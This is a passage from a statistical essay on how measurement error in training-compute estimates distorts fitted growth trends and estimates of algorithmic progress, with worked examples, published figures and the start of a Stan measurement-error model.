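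The difference is larger for counts of models above a threshold. If the threshold lies 1 OOM above the trend and both distributions are normal, 0.6% of true values exceed it, but 2.3% of readings do. Counting readings would therefore give, on average, nearly four times the true number of models above the threshold. In principle, this error could affect Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projects future counts from the historical distribution of compute relative to the largest training run. Its 80% intervals cover uncertainty in chip prices, the length of training runs and that distribution. The inflation is probably far smaller than in this example, because most notable models are much smaller than the largest, which makes the real distribution far wider than 0.4 OOM.

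Correcting a forecast for measurement error means subtracting the error variance τ² from the observed residual variance s², which leaves the variance of the true scatter, σ² = s² − τ². The fit gives only s, so τ has to be estimated separately, and σ is sensitive to that estimate. If s is 0.5, σ is 0.4 when τ is 0.3, but about 0.22 when τ is 0.45.

Since σ² can't be negative, s also sets a ceiling on τ. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports growth of 4.8 times a year for frontier models, with an R² of 0.91. If the release dates were spread evenly over about five years, s would be roughly 0.31 OOM. Independent errors in the readings could then hardly be larger than the 0.30 of a "Confident" label, even though several frontier figures have worse labels. The ceiling isn't firm, because restricting the fit to the largest models leaves out low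 readings and so reduces the scatter among the rest.

Berkson error instead makes forecasts too narrow. Suppose an analyst fills in typical values, and the readings scatter around the line by 0.4 while the true values scatter around the readings by 0.3. The true values then scatter around the line by 0.5, but s is only 0.4. The slope's interval is still correct as long as the typical values are right on average at every date. If utilisation is the only input filled in this way, the effect is tiny, because its true values vary by only about 0.06 OOM within the usual range.

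### Shared errors that drift

If all the readings are wrong by the same factor, the slope doesn't change. For example, using a default utilisation of 0.5 instead of 0.3 for every model raises the whole line by 0.22 OOM. A trend growing at 0.65 OOM a year then crosses a fixed threshold about four months earlier.

A shared error that changes over time is much worse. Suppose it changes by a total of δ OOM, at a steady pace, over a window of T years. The readings then follow

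wᵢ = a′ + (g + δ/T) tᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where a′ is the shifted starting level. The drift has become part of the slope. It leaves the distances from the line exactly as they were, so s is unchanged, and so is the standard error. No check of the residuals can reveal it, because a steady drift in the records looks the same as steady growth in compute.

If δ has a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, a factor of two over the five years, it adds an error of 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 OOM a year. Combining this with the 0.074 from the example gives √(0.074² + 0.06²) = 0.095, and the honest interval becomes 3.1 to 6.4 times a year instead of 3.4 to 5.9. Here the claim about false precision is right, and larger datasets make the problem worse:

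| Models in five years | Reported 90% interval | 90% interval allowing for drift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.4 to 5.9 | 3.1 to 6.4 |
| 200 | 4.1 to 4.9 | 3.5 to 5.7 |
| 2,000 | 4.3 to 4.6 | 3.6 to 5.6 |

With 20 models, the reported interval is a little too narrow. With 2,000, it is about eight times too narrow on the log scale. Collecting more models would barely change the values in the right-hand column.

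The error in hardware-based compute estimates could plausibly drift by a factor of two. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, describe a move in AI training from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s, and apparently towards 8-bit since. They don't know when 8-bit training became widespread, because developers usually don't say which format they use. If an 8-bit format doubles a chip's peak speed and an analyst still assumes 16-bit, estimates for the newest models will be half the true figure, or 0.30 orders of magnitude too low.

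Utilisation may also drift. Epoch AI found that it rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 1.2, among the 22 models for which it had estimates. An analyst who assumed a constant 0.3 while utilisation rose at that rate would estimate compute correctly at the start but underestimate it by a factor of 1.6 after five years. The fitted slope would be 0.04 OOM a year too low, so if recorded growth were 4.5 times a year, true growth would be 4.9. Utilisation could not keep rising by a factor of 1.2 a year, since that would take it from 0.3 to 0.75 in five years, well above the typical range. The error is smaller in Epoch's database because Epoch bases missing values on comparable models from a similar period, and because many estimates don't use utilisation.

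Both of these drifts would make growth look slower than it is. Estimates inferred from benchmark scores can have the opposite bias for newer models. The errors may partly cancel, but an analyst who knows only the possible size of each cannot assume they do and has to widen the interval.

The hardware costs that Pilz and colleagues estimated for AI supercomputers contain both independent and shared errors. They consider each cost uncertain by a factor of about three either way, but still report that costs for leading systems grew 1.9 times a year. Their regressions cover 57 systems over about six years, so independent errors of this size would add only about 0.02 OOM a year to the uncertainty of the slope. But lacking better data, they applied the same 15% discount on chip prices to every system. If the real discount changed over time, this would bias the estimated growth rate, whereas a real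 discount that stayed near some other value would shift all the costs without affecting growth.

Pilz and colleagues cite a report that the chips for the US government's Summit, the leading system of 2019, were discounted by close to 50%. In the extreme case that typical discounts on whole systems fell from 50% to 15% over six years, the early cost estimates would be 1.7 times too high, and true growth would be nearer 2.1 times a year than the reported 1.9. Pilz and colleagues also expect that 15% is too small a discount for the largest buyers, which could mean that recent cost estimates are too high as well and that true growth is slower than reported.

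### Errors shared within a laboratory

An error common to one laboratory's models can make the reported interval too narrow or too wide, depending on when the laboratory released them. In an example with the same 20 models, four laboratories release five models each. The only measurement error is a constant for each laboratory, for instance from a wrong guess about its chips, and these constants have a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM.

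| Order of releases | Reported standard error | Actual standard deviation of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories take turns | 0.071 | 0.062 |
| Each laboratory releases all its models before the next one starts | 0.068 | 0.113 |

When the laboratories alternate over the period, each has early and late models. A laboratory's error raises or lowers both, which adds to the scatter but barely affects the slope, so the reported interval is slightly too wide. When each laboratory's models all come before the next laboratory's, an overestimate for the last laboratory raises only the late end of the fitted line. The analyst would then report growth of 3.5 to 5.8 times a year, when the correct interval is 2.9 to 6.8.

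Giving each laboratory its own starting level in the regression removes errors of this kind, because the slope then depends only on comparisons within a laboratory. This works very well when laboratories take turns, giving a standard error of 0.060. The standard error rises to 0.24 when laboratories follow one another, because each has only about a year of releases for estimating growth. In that case, the data contain little information about the trend that is free of the shared errors, whatever method is used.

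The periods covered by different laboratories' models overlap, but not completely. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the top models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A constant error in one laboratory's estimates does not affect the growth rate fitted to that laboratory alone. Compute grew about 5 times a year at OpenAI (90% interval 3 to 10), 5 at Google DeepMind (4 to 6) and 7 at Meta (5 to 10). These rates are close to the 5.3 for frontier models in general, so errors of this kind probably do not produce the pooled trend. The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest effect, however, and newer companies such as Anthropic have only recent models, so an error in their figures would affect the recent end of the pooled trend.

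### Readings of unequal quality

Independent errors of different sizes still leave the slope right on average, but they can make its standard error wrong. The ordinary formula uses one s for the whole chart, even though an error for a model near either end of the window changes the slope much more than the same error for one in the middle.

Suppose the first 15 of the 20 models have a τ of 0.30 and the newest five have a τ of 0.91, the value for a "Speculative" label. On average the analyst would report a standard error of about 0.096, but the fitted slope's actual standard deviation would be 0.112. The reported interval would be 3.1 to 6.4 times a year, when it should be 2.9 to 6.8. If the five imprecise readings were instead in the middle of the window, the reported interval would be too wide.

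Bootstrapping mostly accounts for this. It resamples each model together with its date, so some resamples contain several outliers at one end of the date range, and the spread of fitted slopes reflects their effect. It needs a fair number of models to work well, and it doesn't correct for drift, because every resample contains the same drift.

Weighting is better if the sizes of the errors are known. Each reading gets a weight of 1 / (σ² + τᵢ²), which is 4.0 for the good readings in the example and 1.0 for the poor ones. The standard error falls to 0.095 and is now correct. Leaving out σ² is an easy mistake to make, but with weights of 1/τᵢ², a model whose developer published an exact figure would dominate the fit, even though its true compute may lie far from the trend.

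### Record models and other selection

People who study the frontier often keep only the largest models, which they can identify only from compute estimates. Suppose five models have the same true compute, and each estimate has an error with standard deviation τ = 0.61 OOM. As with the best of five benchmark scores, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high. The compute of the model that appears to hold the record is therefore overstated by an average of 1.16 × 0.61 = 0.71 OOM, or about a factor of five.

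A constant overstatement would not change the slope, but the overstatement grows if secrecy has made the newest readings less accurate. If τ rises from 0.30 to 0.61 over five years, the overstatement rises from 0.35 to 0.71 OOM. This adds 0.07 OOM a year to the slope, so true growth of 4.5 times a year appears as 5.3. The effect is weaker in practice because real models differ in size, which makes the highest reading more likely to belong to a large model. If model sizes have a scatter of 0.4 OOM, the highest of five readings lies on average 0.58 OOM above the trend at the start and 0.85 at the end, so the slope is too high by about 0.05 OOM a year. A standard error does not account for this upward bias.

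Record-setting models can distort fitted trends even when their compute estimates are accurate. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) warned against fitting trends to record-setting compute budgets, because outliers are likely to dominate them. They cite a 2021 analysis in which Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because the largest model of 2020, GPT-3, used only 1.5 times the compute of the largest model of 2017, the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero. That comparison implies growth of 0.07 OOM a year over about 2.6 years. If both figures had a τ of 0.30, error alone would give this rate a standard deviation of 0.16 OOM a year, and an interval from about 0.6 to 2.2 times a year. Even the top of that range is well below the general trend. Most of the gap comes from AlphaGo Zero, whose true compute was extraordinary for its time,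 and better measurement would not have changed the result.

Epoch AI has since estimated that growth in frontier training compute after 2018 was 4.2 times a year without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and 3.3 times a year with them. Most of the compute for those two systems went into simulating games to generate data. Leaving them out is reasonable, and it raises the slope by 0.10 OOM a year, which is more than the standard error in the example with 20 models.

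The definition of the frontier matters even more. Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as large-scale if its log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its period. That rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year for the data from 2010 to May 2024, with an interval from 3.4 to 4.0. The newer rule, which takes the ten largest models at each release date, gives 5.3 times a year, with an interval from 4.9 to 5.7. Each interval is valid for its own set of models, but neither reflects how much the estimate depends on the choice of rule.

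Varying the number of models that count as the frontier is a rough check for bias from selecting the top models on noisy estimates. If growing errors were inflating the highest estimates, the slope should be steepest for the smallest groups. Epoch AI tried every group size from the top five to the top 20 and got slopes between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year, with 5.3 for the top five and 5.4 for the top 20. This counts against a large effect, but all the groups rely on the same estimates, so the check would miss a bias that affected them equally.

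A model also drops out of the fit if nobody can estimate its compute. Epoch AI's database had 70 notable base models in 2023, but compute figures for only 44 of them. If the missing models are typically larger than the rest in recent years, the fitted growth is too slow.

Missing data affected the results when Epoch AI split compute growth into its causes. Chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. These multiply to 3.6, but the compute figures grew by 4.2. Epoch attributed the gap to different models lacking data for each factor, and supported this by finding growth of a factor of 4.3 among models that had all three. Selecting models by what their developers disclosed therefore changed the slope by 0.06 OOM a year, as much as the shared drift in the example.

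### How published growth rates get their intervals

Published intervals for compute growth usually come from a bootstrap over models, but their confidence levels differ. Dividing each half-width by 1.28 for an 80% interval, 1.645 for 90% or 1.96 for 95% gives an approximate standard error, which can be compared across intervals.

| Source and models | Growth per year | Interval | Standard error (OOM a year) |
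|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2010 to 2022 | 4.4 | 3.8 to 5.3 (95%) | 0.037 |
| Epoch AI, notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 (90%) | 0.030 |
| Epoch AI, ten largest at release, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 (90%) | 0.020 |
| Epoch AI, split into causes, largest models since 2018 | 4.2 | 3.7 to 4.6 (80%) | 0.036 |
| Epoch AI, training durations, frontier models | 4.8 | 4.1 to 5.6 (90%) | 0.041 |

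The second and fourth rows have nearly the same printed interval, yet the second is more precise. The first two rows show how little precision a larger dataset can add. The number of models rose from 98 to 333, which should have cut the standard error by almost half if nothing else had changed, and the longer window should have cut it further, but the standard error fell by only about 18%. The added models must have been more scattered, or their dates more bunched together. The intervals alone do not show whether any extra scatter came from real differences between models or from larger measurement errors.

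In each of 1,000 bootstrap rounds, Sevilla and colleagues resampled the data and multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between 1/2 and 2 to account for uncertainty in the estimates. They drew the number from a log-uniform distribution, so every shift between −0.30 and +0.30 OOM was equally likely. This range matched the differences they had found when they estimated the compute of a few papers by two methods. Epoch AI's 2024 update reports a bootstrap but does not mention multiplying the estimates by random factors.

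The random factors address the wrong problem. Multiplying a reading by a random factor adds a second error e′ to the e it already contains, and the variance around the line becomes σ² + τ² + τ′². The original error is still there, and the interval now counts measurement error twice. If an analyst added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the 20-model example, the standard error would rise from the correct 0.074 to 0.086, and the interval would widen to 3.2 to 6.2 times a year. (SIMEX also adds noise on purpose, but it then extrapolates back to a dataset with none.)

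The factors did little harm in practice because their standard deviation is only 0.17 OOM, a little more than half the τ of a "Confident" label. They would raise the standard error in the example from 0.074 to 0.078. With readings as scattered as those of Epoch's notable models, they would widen the interval by less than half a percent. The greater weakness is that Sevilla and colleagues drew a separate factor for each model. Independent factors represent the kind of error that the scatter already reflects, and they don't account for drift, which does make the interval too narrow.

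The method would be useful with a small change: in each bootstrap round, the analyst would draw one value of δ for the whole dataset and add δ(tᵢ − t̄)/T to every log compute. With a standard deviation of 0.3 for δ, this gives the range of 3.1 to 6.4 in the drift example. Adding noise is correct here because a shared drift doesn't affect the scatter, so no error is counted twice. The hard part is choosing the standard deviation, which can't be estimated from the compute figures and has to come from evidence about chips, number formats and utilisation.

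The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), is that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, which is 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for this rate, from 4 to 6, implies a standard error of about 0.05 OOM a year. A shared drift with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM over six years would add a second error of 0.05 OOM a year and widen the interval to roughly 3.8 to 6.6. This would make little difference to a one-year forecast, but over five years it would raise the ratio between the top and bottom of the range from about 8 to about 16.

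## Error in the explanatory quantity: flattened slopes and misassigned progress

On a chart of compute against date, an error in a compute estimate moves a point up or down. Compute goes on the horizontal axis when analysts use it to explain capability, for instance to estimate how much a model improves with ten times as much compute. Errors then move points sideways, and even independent errors flatten the fitted slope. If the regression also includes release date, part of the effect of compute shows up as an effect of time.

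Analysts usually interpret the effect of time as algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Progress of 3 times a year means a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute. This progress includes gains from better training data, so some researchers prefer the term "software progress".

### Why the slope flattens

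For models released at about the same time, suppose that

yᵢ = a + b xᵢ + vᵢ

Here y is capability, x is true log compute, b is the capability gained per OOM of compute, and v is everything else that makes a model better or worse. The analyst doesn't know x and uses the reading w = x + e instead. In a large sample, the least-squares slope is the covariance of y and w divided by the variance of w. Classical error is unrelated to x and v, so it leaves the covariance at bσ². But it adds τ² to the variance, which gives

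b̂ = bσ² / (σ² + τ²) = λb

This is attenuation, and λ is the reliability ratio. It happens because a very high compute estimate is more likely than not to be an overestimate. Models at the right-hand end of the chart therefore tend to have less compute than recorded, and less capability than the true line predicts for their recorded compute. The opposite happens at the left-hand end, so the fitted line is too flat.

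*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Suppose that on this scale the true slope b is 0.4, true compute has a spread σ of 0.8 OOM, and v has a standard deviation of 0.2. If τ is 0.4, then λ = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8, and the fitted slope is 0.32 instead of 0.40.

| Models | Typical 90% interval for b | Chance that the interval contains 0.40 |
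|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 63% |
| 200 | 0.29 to 0.35 | under 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 to 0.33 | practically zero |

The reported interval fails because it is centred on the wrong value, and more data only narrows it around 0.32. Noise in the compute figures makes the interval slightly wider, since it raises the standard error from 0.25/√n to 0.27/√n. A bootstrap over models would not help, because every resample has the same attenuation.

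### Regressing in both directions

The analyst can also swap the axes and regress compute on capability. Compute is then the outcome, so its errors add scatter without bias. The trouble now comes from v, which acts as noise in the explanatory variable. Let R be the share of the variance in capability that true compute accounts for. Turning the new slope upside down, to get capability per OOM again, gives b/R in a large sample. R is at most 1, so this is too steep, whereas λb is too flat:

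λb ≤ b ≤ b/R

In the example, R is 0.1024 / 0.1424 = 0.72. The first regression gives a slope of 0.32 and the reverse regression gives 0.56, with the true slope of 0.40 between them. Calculating this range doesn't require an estimate of τ. The first slope divided by the second is λR, which equals r², where r is the correlation between recorded compute and capability. If r is 0.9, the slopes differ by only 23%, and measurement error cannot matter much. If r is 0.5, they differ by a factor of four.

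The range is valid only if the errors in compute are classical and v is unrelated to true compute. If laboratories with more compute also have better researchers, v rises with x, and both slopes can be too steep. Each slope also has sampling error, which matters in small datasets.

### Compute and release date together

Newer models have more compute and better algorithms. To separate the two, analysts add release date to the regression:

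yᵢ = a + b xᵢ + c tᵢ + vᵢ

Here c is the capability gained per year at fixed compute. A year of algorithmic progress raises capability as much as c/b orders of magnitude (OOM) of additional compute, so c/b is the rate of algorithmic progress in OOM per year.

A regression on recorded compute and release date estimates b from the part of recorded compute that release date does not predict. Compute follows x = a′ + gt + u, so this part is u + e, with variance σ² + τ². Its covariance with capability is bσ², so the slope is again λb.

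The estimate of c follows from the total growth in capability, bg + c a year. Errors in compute do not change this total, and the fitted line has to reproduce it. A coefficient of λb accounts for only λbg of the growth, which leaves

ĉ = c + b(1 − λ)g

The capability that the flattened slope no longer credits to compute has moved to the time term. Dividing ĉ by b̂ gives the estimated rate of algorithmic progress:

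ĉ/b̂ = (c/b)/λ + g(1 − λ)/λ

Both effects raise the estimate, because the numerator is too large and the denominator too small. Suppose that true progress c/b is 0.5 OOM a year (a factor of 3.2) and that compute grows at 0.65 OOM a year. If b is 0.4, then c is 0.2 and capability grows by 0.46 a year. If λ is 0.8, the estimate is 0.625 + 0.1625 = 0.79 OOM a year (a factor of 6.1).

| τ (OOM) | λ | Estimated algorithmic progress | Estimated capability gain per year at fixed compute |
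|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 times a year | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | 4.6 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 6.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.61 | 0.63 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 0.91 | 0.44 | 97 | 0.35 |

Apart from 0.40, the nonzero values of τ correspond to figures that Epoch AI labels Confident, Likely and Speculative. The estimate of algorithmic progress is far more sensitive than the values in the last column, because its denominator is a shrinking slope.

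These errors do not affect a forecast of capability if compute keeps growing on trend, because b̂g + ĉ equals bg + c, but they do if compute departs from the trend. If compute stopped growing, capability in the example would rise by 0.20 a year, but an analyst whose figures had a τ of 0.61 would predict 0.30. An analyst who ignores the error will therefore underestimate the effect of a slowdown in compute growth or a legal limit on compute.

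Regressing compute on capability and date instead underestimates algorithmic progress. The estimate is R(c/b) − (1 − R)g, which in the example is 0.18 OOM a year, or a factor of 1.5. An analyst who ran both regressions would report a range of 1.5 to 6.1 times a year, which contains the true value of 3.2.

### Only the spread at a given date counts

When the regression includes date, λ depends only on the spread of compute among models released at the same time. Errors of a factor of two or three can therefore matter even in a dataset that runs from small early models to enormous recent ones, where they look negligible compared with the full range of compute.

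Suppose the models in the example appear evenly over five years. Growth in compute then adds 0.88 to the variance of x, for a total of 1.52. With a τ of 0.4, an analyst who used the total spread would calculate a reliability ratio of 0.90 and expect an estimate of 4.2 times a year, but the regression would give 6.1. Over ten years the ratio would rise to 0.96 and the estimate would still be 6.1, because a longer history makes compute look more reliably measured without reducing the bias.

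This affects an argument in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, where Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated how progress in computer vision depends on compute and on researchers' skill. In their pooled data of 136 models, 1% more compute went with about 0.15% faster progress. They warned that noise in their compute figures would attenuate this number, but found two points reassuring. The first was that they had averaged compute estimates from several methods. If the methods have independent errors, averaging two estimates that each have a τ of 0.4 reduces τ to 0.28 and would raise λ in the example from 0.80 to 0.89. Averaging would not remove errors caused by assumptions that the methods share.

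They also argued that small errors should matter little because compute in their data spans many orders of magnitude. But their regression compares models within the same year, and the data run from 2012 to 2021. Growth over those years could account for much of the range, and that part of the range does not reduce the bias in a within-year comparison. The bias would at least work against their conclusion that AI research depends unusually heavily on compute. Their pooled estimates imply that compute should receive about 34% of research spending. If λ were 0.8 and the estimated effect of skill did not change, the corrected share would be 39%. Teams with more compute may also have more skilled researchers, in which case the skill coefficient would absorb some of the effect of compute, as the time term does.

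Error in compute estimates distorts studies of frontier models more than studies of models of all sizes. Epoch AI's compute estimates for notable models had a mean squared distance of 3.27 from the trend, compared with 0.74 for models among the ten largest at release. If τ were 0.61 in both groups, λ would be 0.89 for the notable models and 0.50 for the ten largest. With the true rates from the example, a regression would estimate algorithmic progress of 4.4 times a year in the first group and 46 times a year in the second.

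Compute and date are highly correlated in these regressions. If the data are exact, this collinearity only widens the interval, and the analyst can see that the two effects are hard to separate. It also creates bias when compute is noisy, because the less compute varies at a given date, the larger the share of the remaining variation that is error.

### Assumed utilisation leaves the slope alone

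Berkson error does not cause attenuation. Suppose the analyst knows the chips, peak speed and training time for every model, but assumes that utilisation was 0.3 in every case. True log compute is then x = w + d, where d is the log of real utilisation divided by 0.3. Substituting this into the capability equation gives

yᵢ = a + b wᵢ + c tᵢ + (b dᵢ + vᵢ)

If d is unrelated to recorded compute and to date, it only adds to the scatter, and least squares estimates both b and c correctly. The residuals include the extra scatter, so the standard errors are right as well. If typical utilisation is really 0.4, d averages 0.12, which changes only the intercept.

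The result fails if utilisation depends on the size of the run. Suppose utilisation falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as recorded compute rises by three orders of magnitude (OOM), because very large clusters are harder to keep busy. True compute then rises by only 2.78 OOM, and the fitted slope is 7% too low. Utilisation may also change over time. If it rises by a factor of 1.1 a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, true compute grows 0.04 OOM a year faster than recorded compute. The fit assigns this difference to the time term, so algorithmic progress of 3.2 times a year is estimated as 3.5. Both errors are small compared with those in the earlier table. The result also assumes a straight-line relationship. If y were a raw benchmark score that levels off near 100%, variation in d would flatten the fitted curve.

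It can be hard to tell whether an error is classical or Berkson. Besiroglu and colleagues counted compute for the final training run only, leaving out the trial runs developers make to choose settings. They expected this to attenuate their estimate because the ratio of total to final compute varies. But if this ratio is unrelated to the size of the final run, total compute is the recorded figure times a random multiplier, so the error is Berkson on the log scale and causes no attenuation. The error is classical if the ratio is unrelated to total compute, as when teams with equal budgets split them differently between trials and the final run.

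### Compute inferred from scores

Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores for some models from secretive developers. Using these estimates to explain capability is circular and can bias the results in either direction.

Suppose the curve that links scores to compute is a straight line with the correct slope b, fitted to models from date t₀. The inferred compute of a model released at date t is

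w = x + (c/b)(t − t₀) + v/b

The last two terms are errors. A later model scores higher partly because algorithms have improved, but on the old line the whole improvement counts as an effect of compute. Likewise, a model that is unusually good for its compute gets too high a reading.

If every compute figure came from this line, recorded compute would predict capability perfectly, leaving no variation for release date to explain. The regression would then estimate zero algorithmic progress, with a standard error of zero. In this case, ignoring measurement error does produce false precision.

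In real datasets, only some compute figures are inferred, and the bias can then reverse. Suppose that 30% of the models in the five-year example, chosen at random, have compute inferred from a line fitted at the start, and the rest have exact figures. By the end, the inferred figures are 2.5 OOM too high on average. Among models of the same date, this gap acts like a very large measurement error, which flattens the slope and raises estimated progress to about 11 times a year, although the true rate is still 3.2 times.

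A line fitted to models of the same date would avoid this bias. Epoch AI comes closer to this by restricting its curves to models of similar efficiency. But a figure taken from such a line adds no new information to an estimate of b, because the line already assumes a value for b.

Epoch AI records in its database how it estimated each figure, so analysts can follow its advice to leave out the inferred ones. Leaving them out avoids a circular estimate but makes the sample less complete, because it removes some of the most capable closed models.

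### Published estimates of algorithmic progress

Many discussions of algorithmic progress start from a rate of 3 times a year, which comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That study, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covered pre-training between 2012 and 2023. It used parameter and token counts instead of a single compute figure, so errors in either count could shrink its coefficients toward zero. Ho reviews the evidence in a 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reports that updated data give a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

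Ho's essay focuses on a different weakness, the 2024 model's assumption that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. In the notation used here, differences in software are part of v. If laboratories with more compute also have better software, b̂ is too large and algorithmic progress looks too slow, the opposite of the effect of classical error. The two biases could partly cancel, so a plausible slope does not prove that the compute figures are accurate.

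Ho and colleagues tried several methods in their 2025 paper, and compute error affects each one differently. The slopes below are in capability units per OOM, converted from the paper's natural-log scale. The third slope is derived from the paper's other results.

| Method | Slope on compute | Algorithmic progress per year | Likely effect of classical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope from three families of Llama models | 0.39 | 6 times (1 to 50 across families) | Small |
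| Slope from all models, ignoring date | 0.51 | 2.7 times (1.1 to 6.5) | Raises the estimate |
| Compute and date in one regression | about 0.28 | 20 times (7 to 40) | Raises the estimate |
| Falling compute at similar capability | none | median about 10 times (2 to 400) | Raises the estimate |

The first method, which they prefer, is well protected from attenuation. Each family contains four models that Meta trained in the same way, so the slope comes from comparing models with the same algorithms. An error shared by a whole family would not affect the slope. Meta's disclosures also help, and Epoch AI gives Llama 3 as an example of a model with known training compute. However, the method uses very little data. The three families give slopes from 0.28 to 0.46, and central estimates of progress from 4× to 20× a year.

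Ho and colleagues then subtract the effect of compute from each model's capability and fit the remainder, which they call algorithmic quality, against date. Compute error is now in the outcome, so it adds noise but no bias as long as they select models by capability. When they instead selected the models with the highest algorithmic quality at each date, the estimate rose from 6 to 9 times a year. This selection favours models whose compute is underestimated, because they look more efficient than they are. That would steepen the trend if the errors or the number of competing models grew over time. But the estimate may also have risen because the most efficient models really did improve faster.

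Ignoring date causes a different error, which Ho and colleagues point out. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a slope fitted to all of them includes some of the effect of better algorithms. In the running example, with a τ of 0.4, this method would give a slope of 0.52 instead of 0.40, and progress of 1.7 times a year instead of 3.2. Attenuation makes the progress estimate less wrong, since exact compute figures would give 1.4.

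The third method, the two-predictor regression derived above, gives the highest central estimate of the four. Ho and colleagues caution that compute and algorithms improved together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. They do not cite errors in the compute figures as a cause. Such errors would produce a low slope and a high rate of progress, but the interval of 7 to 40 overlaps most of the range from the Llama families, so there may be no real disagreement to explain.

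### Noise and the cheapest model

The fourth method does not use a slope on compute. The analyst picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits a line to their compute over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute figures and a capability index averaged from ten benchmarks. Across capability levels, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median factor of 16 per year and a weighted average factor of about 60.

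Compute is the outcome here, so error in it does not attenuate the slope, but choosing the lowest reading creates a bias. Suppose ten models reach a capability level within a year, all with the same true compute. If τ is 0.4, the lowest of the ten readings is on average 0.62 OOM below the first, so the record appears to fall by a factor of four although nothing has improved. If τ is 0.61, it appears to fall by a factor of nine.

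Scher ran into this problem when a few wrong entries in Epoch's database, including those for two small models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, led early versions of the analysis to give rates of around 200× a year. Scher corrected the influential entries by hand and warned that ordinary noise could still determine the trend. An overestimate matters much less, because a model with high recorded compute affects the line only if it was the first to reach its level.

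If noise were driving the results, including less reliable compute figures should raise the estimated rate of progress. The median rate did rise, from 13 times a year with Confident figures only to 16 with Likely ones added and 70 with all models, but the weighted averages changed little, at 47, 57 and 55. Each step also changes which models are included, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of measurement error.

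A comparison between two models with well-documented training is less vulnerable to compute errors. Scher calculated compute for Qwen2.5-72B and for Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later. The newer model did better with about a tenth of the compute, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 40 times a year. If each compute figure had an error of 0.1 OOM, that rate would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. Fast progress is therefore hard to dismiss as an artefact of bad compute figures, although this is only one pair, and Scher picked it partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency.

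The time between two models affects the estimated rate of progress as much as the error in their compute does. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the compute. Compounded over twelve months, that is a rate of 5¹², or 244 million times a year. By contrast, Ho's essay compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released five years later, and gets a rate of 2 to 5 times a year. Over five years, a threefold error in one compute figure changes the annual rate by only a factor of 1.25.

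The Scher and Ho estimates also measure different things. Scher measures how quickly later developers, who can train on the outputs of existing models, match a capability that someone has already reached. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on such outputs from their main analysis because they wanted to measure the effect of compute in the final training run. Neither study shows that compute error accounts for the gap between the estimates of 6 and 60 times a year.

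Prices offer a check that does not involve training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, cites a study in which Gundlach and colleagues examined the price of reaching a given benchmark score with open models. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated that efficiency rose about threefold a year. Errors in training compute cannot inflate that figure, but it reflects the cost of running models, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training them.

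### Correcting an estimate

Solving the two-predictor formula for the true rate gives

c/b = λ(ĉ/b̂ + g) − g

Applying this to the 20 times a year from Ho and colleagues' single regression, with g at 0.65, gives 13 times a year if λ is 0.9, 8 if it is 0.8, and 5 if it is 0.7. Modest disagreements about data quality therefore change the answer by more than a factor of two. These values of λ are illustrative, not estimates for that dataset.

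To estimate λ, an analyst would subtract τ² from the variance of recorded compute around its trend, then divide by the original variance. In the running example, that variance is 0.80 and the uncorrected estimate is 6.1 times a year. The right τ of 0.4 corrects the estimate to 3.2, but assuming 0.3 would give 4.2 and assuming 0.5 would give 2.2. A single corrected number would hide this dependence, so the analyst needs to carry the uncertainty about τ through to the final interval, which a probabilistic program can do.

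## Writing the error into a probabilistic program

Carrying measurement error through to the final interval takes little code. *Bayesian measurement error model*, a page from an older edition of Stan's user guide, turns an ordinary regression into a measurement-error model by adding two lines and changing a third.

### From a regression to a measurement-error model

In Stan, a line with a tilde gives the distribution of the quantity on its left, and `normal` takes a mean and a standard deviation. Besides its priors, an ordinary regression of capability y on recorded log compute w needs only one such line:

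```stan
y ~ normal(a + b * w, sigma_y);
```

The measurement-error version treats true compute x as missing data. The priors on a, b and sigma_y stay as they were, and the rest becomes:

```stan
data {
  int<lower=0> N;         // number of models
  vector[N] w;            // recorded log compute
  vector[N] y;            // capability
  real<lower=0> tau;      // measurement error, known
}
parameters {
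  vector[N] x;            // true log compute
  real mu_x;              // average of the true values
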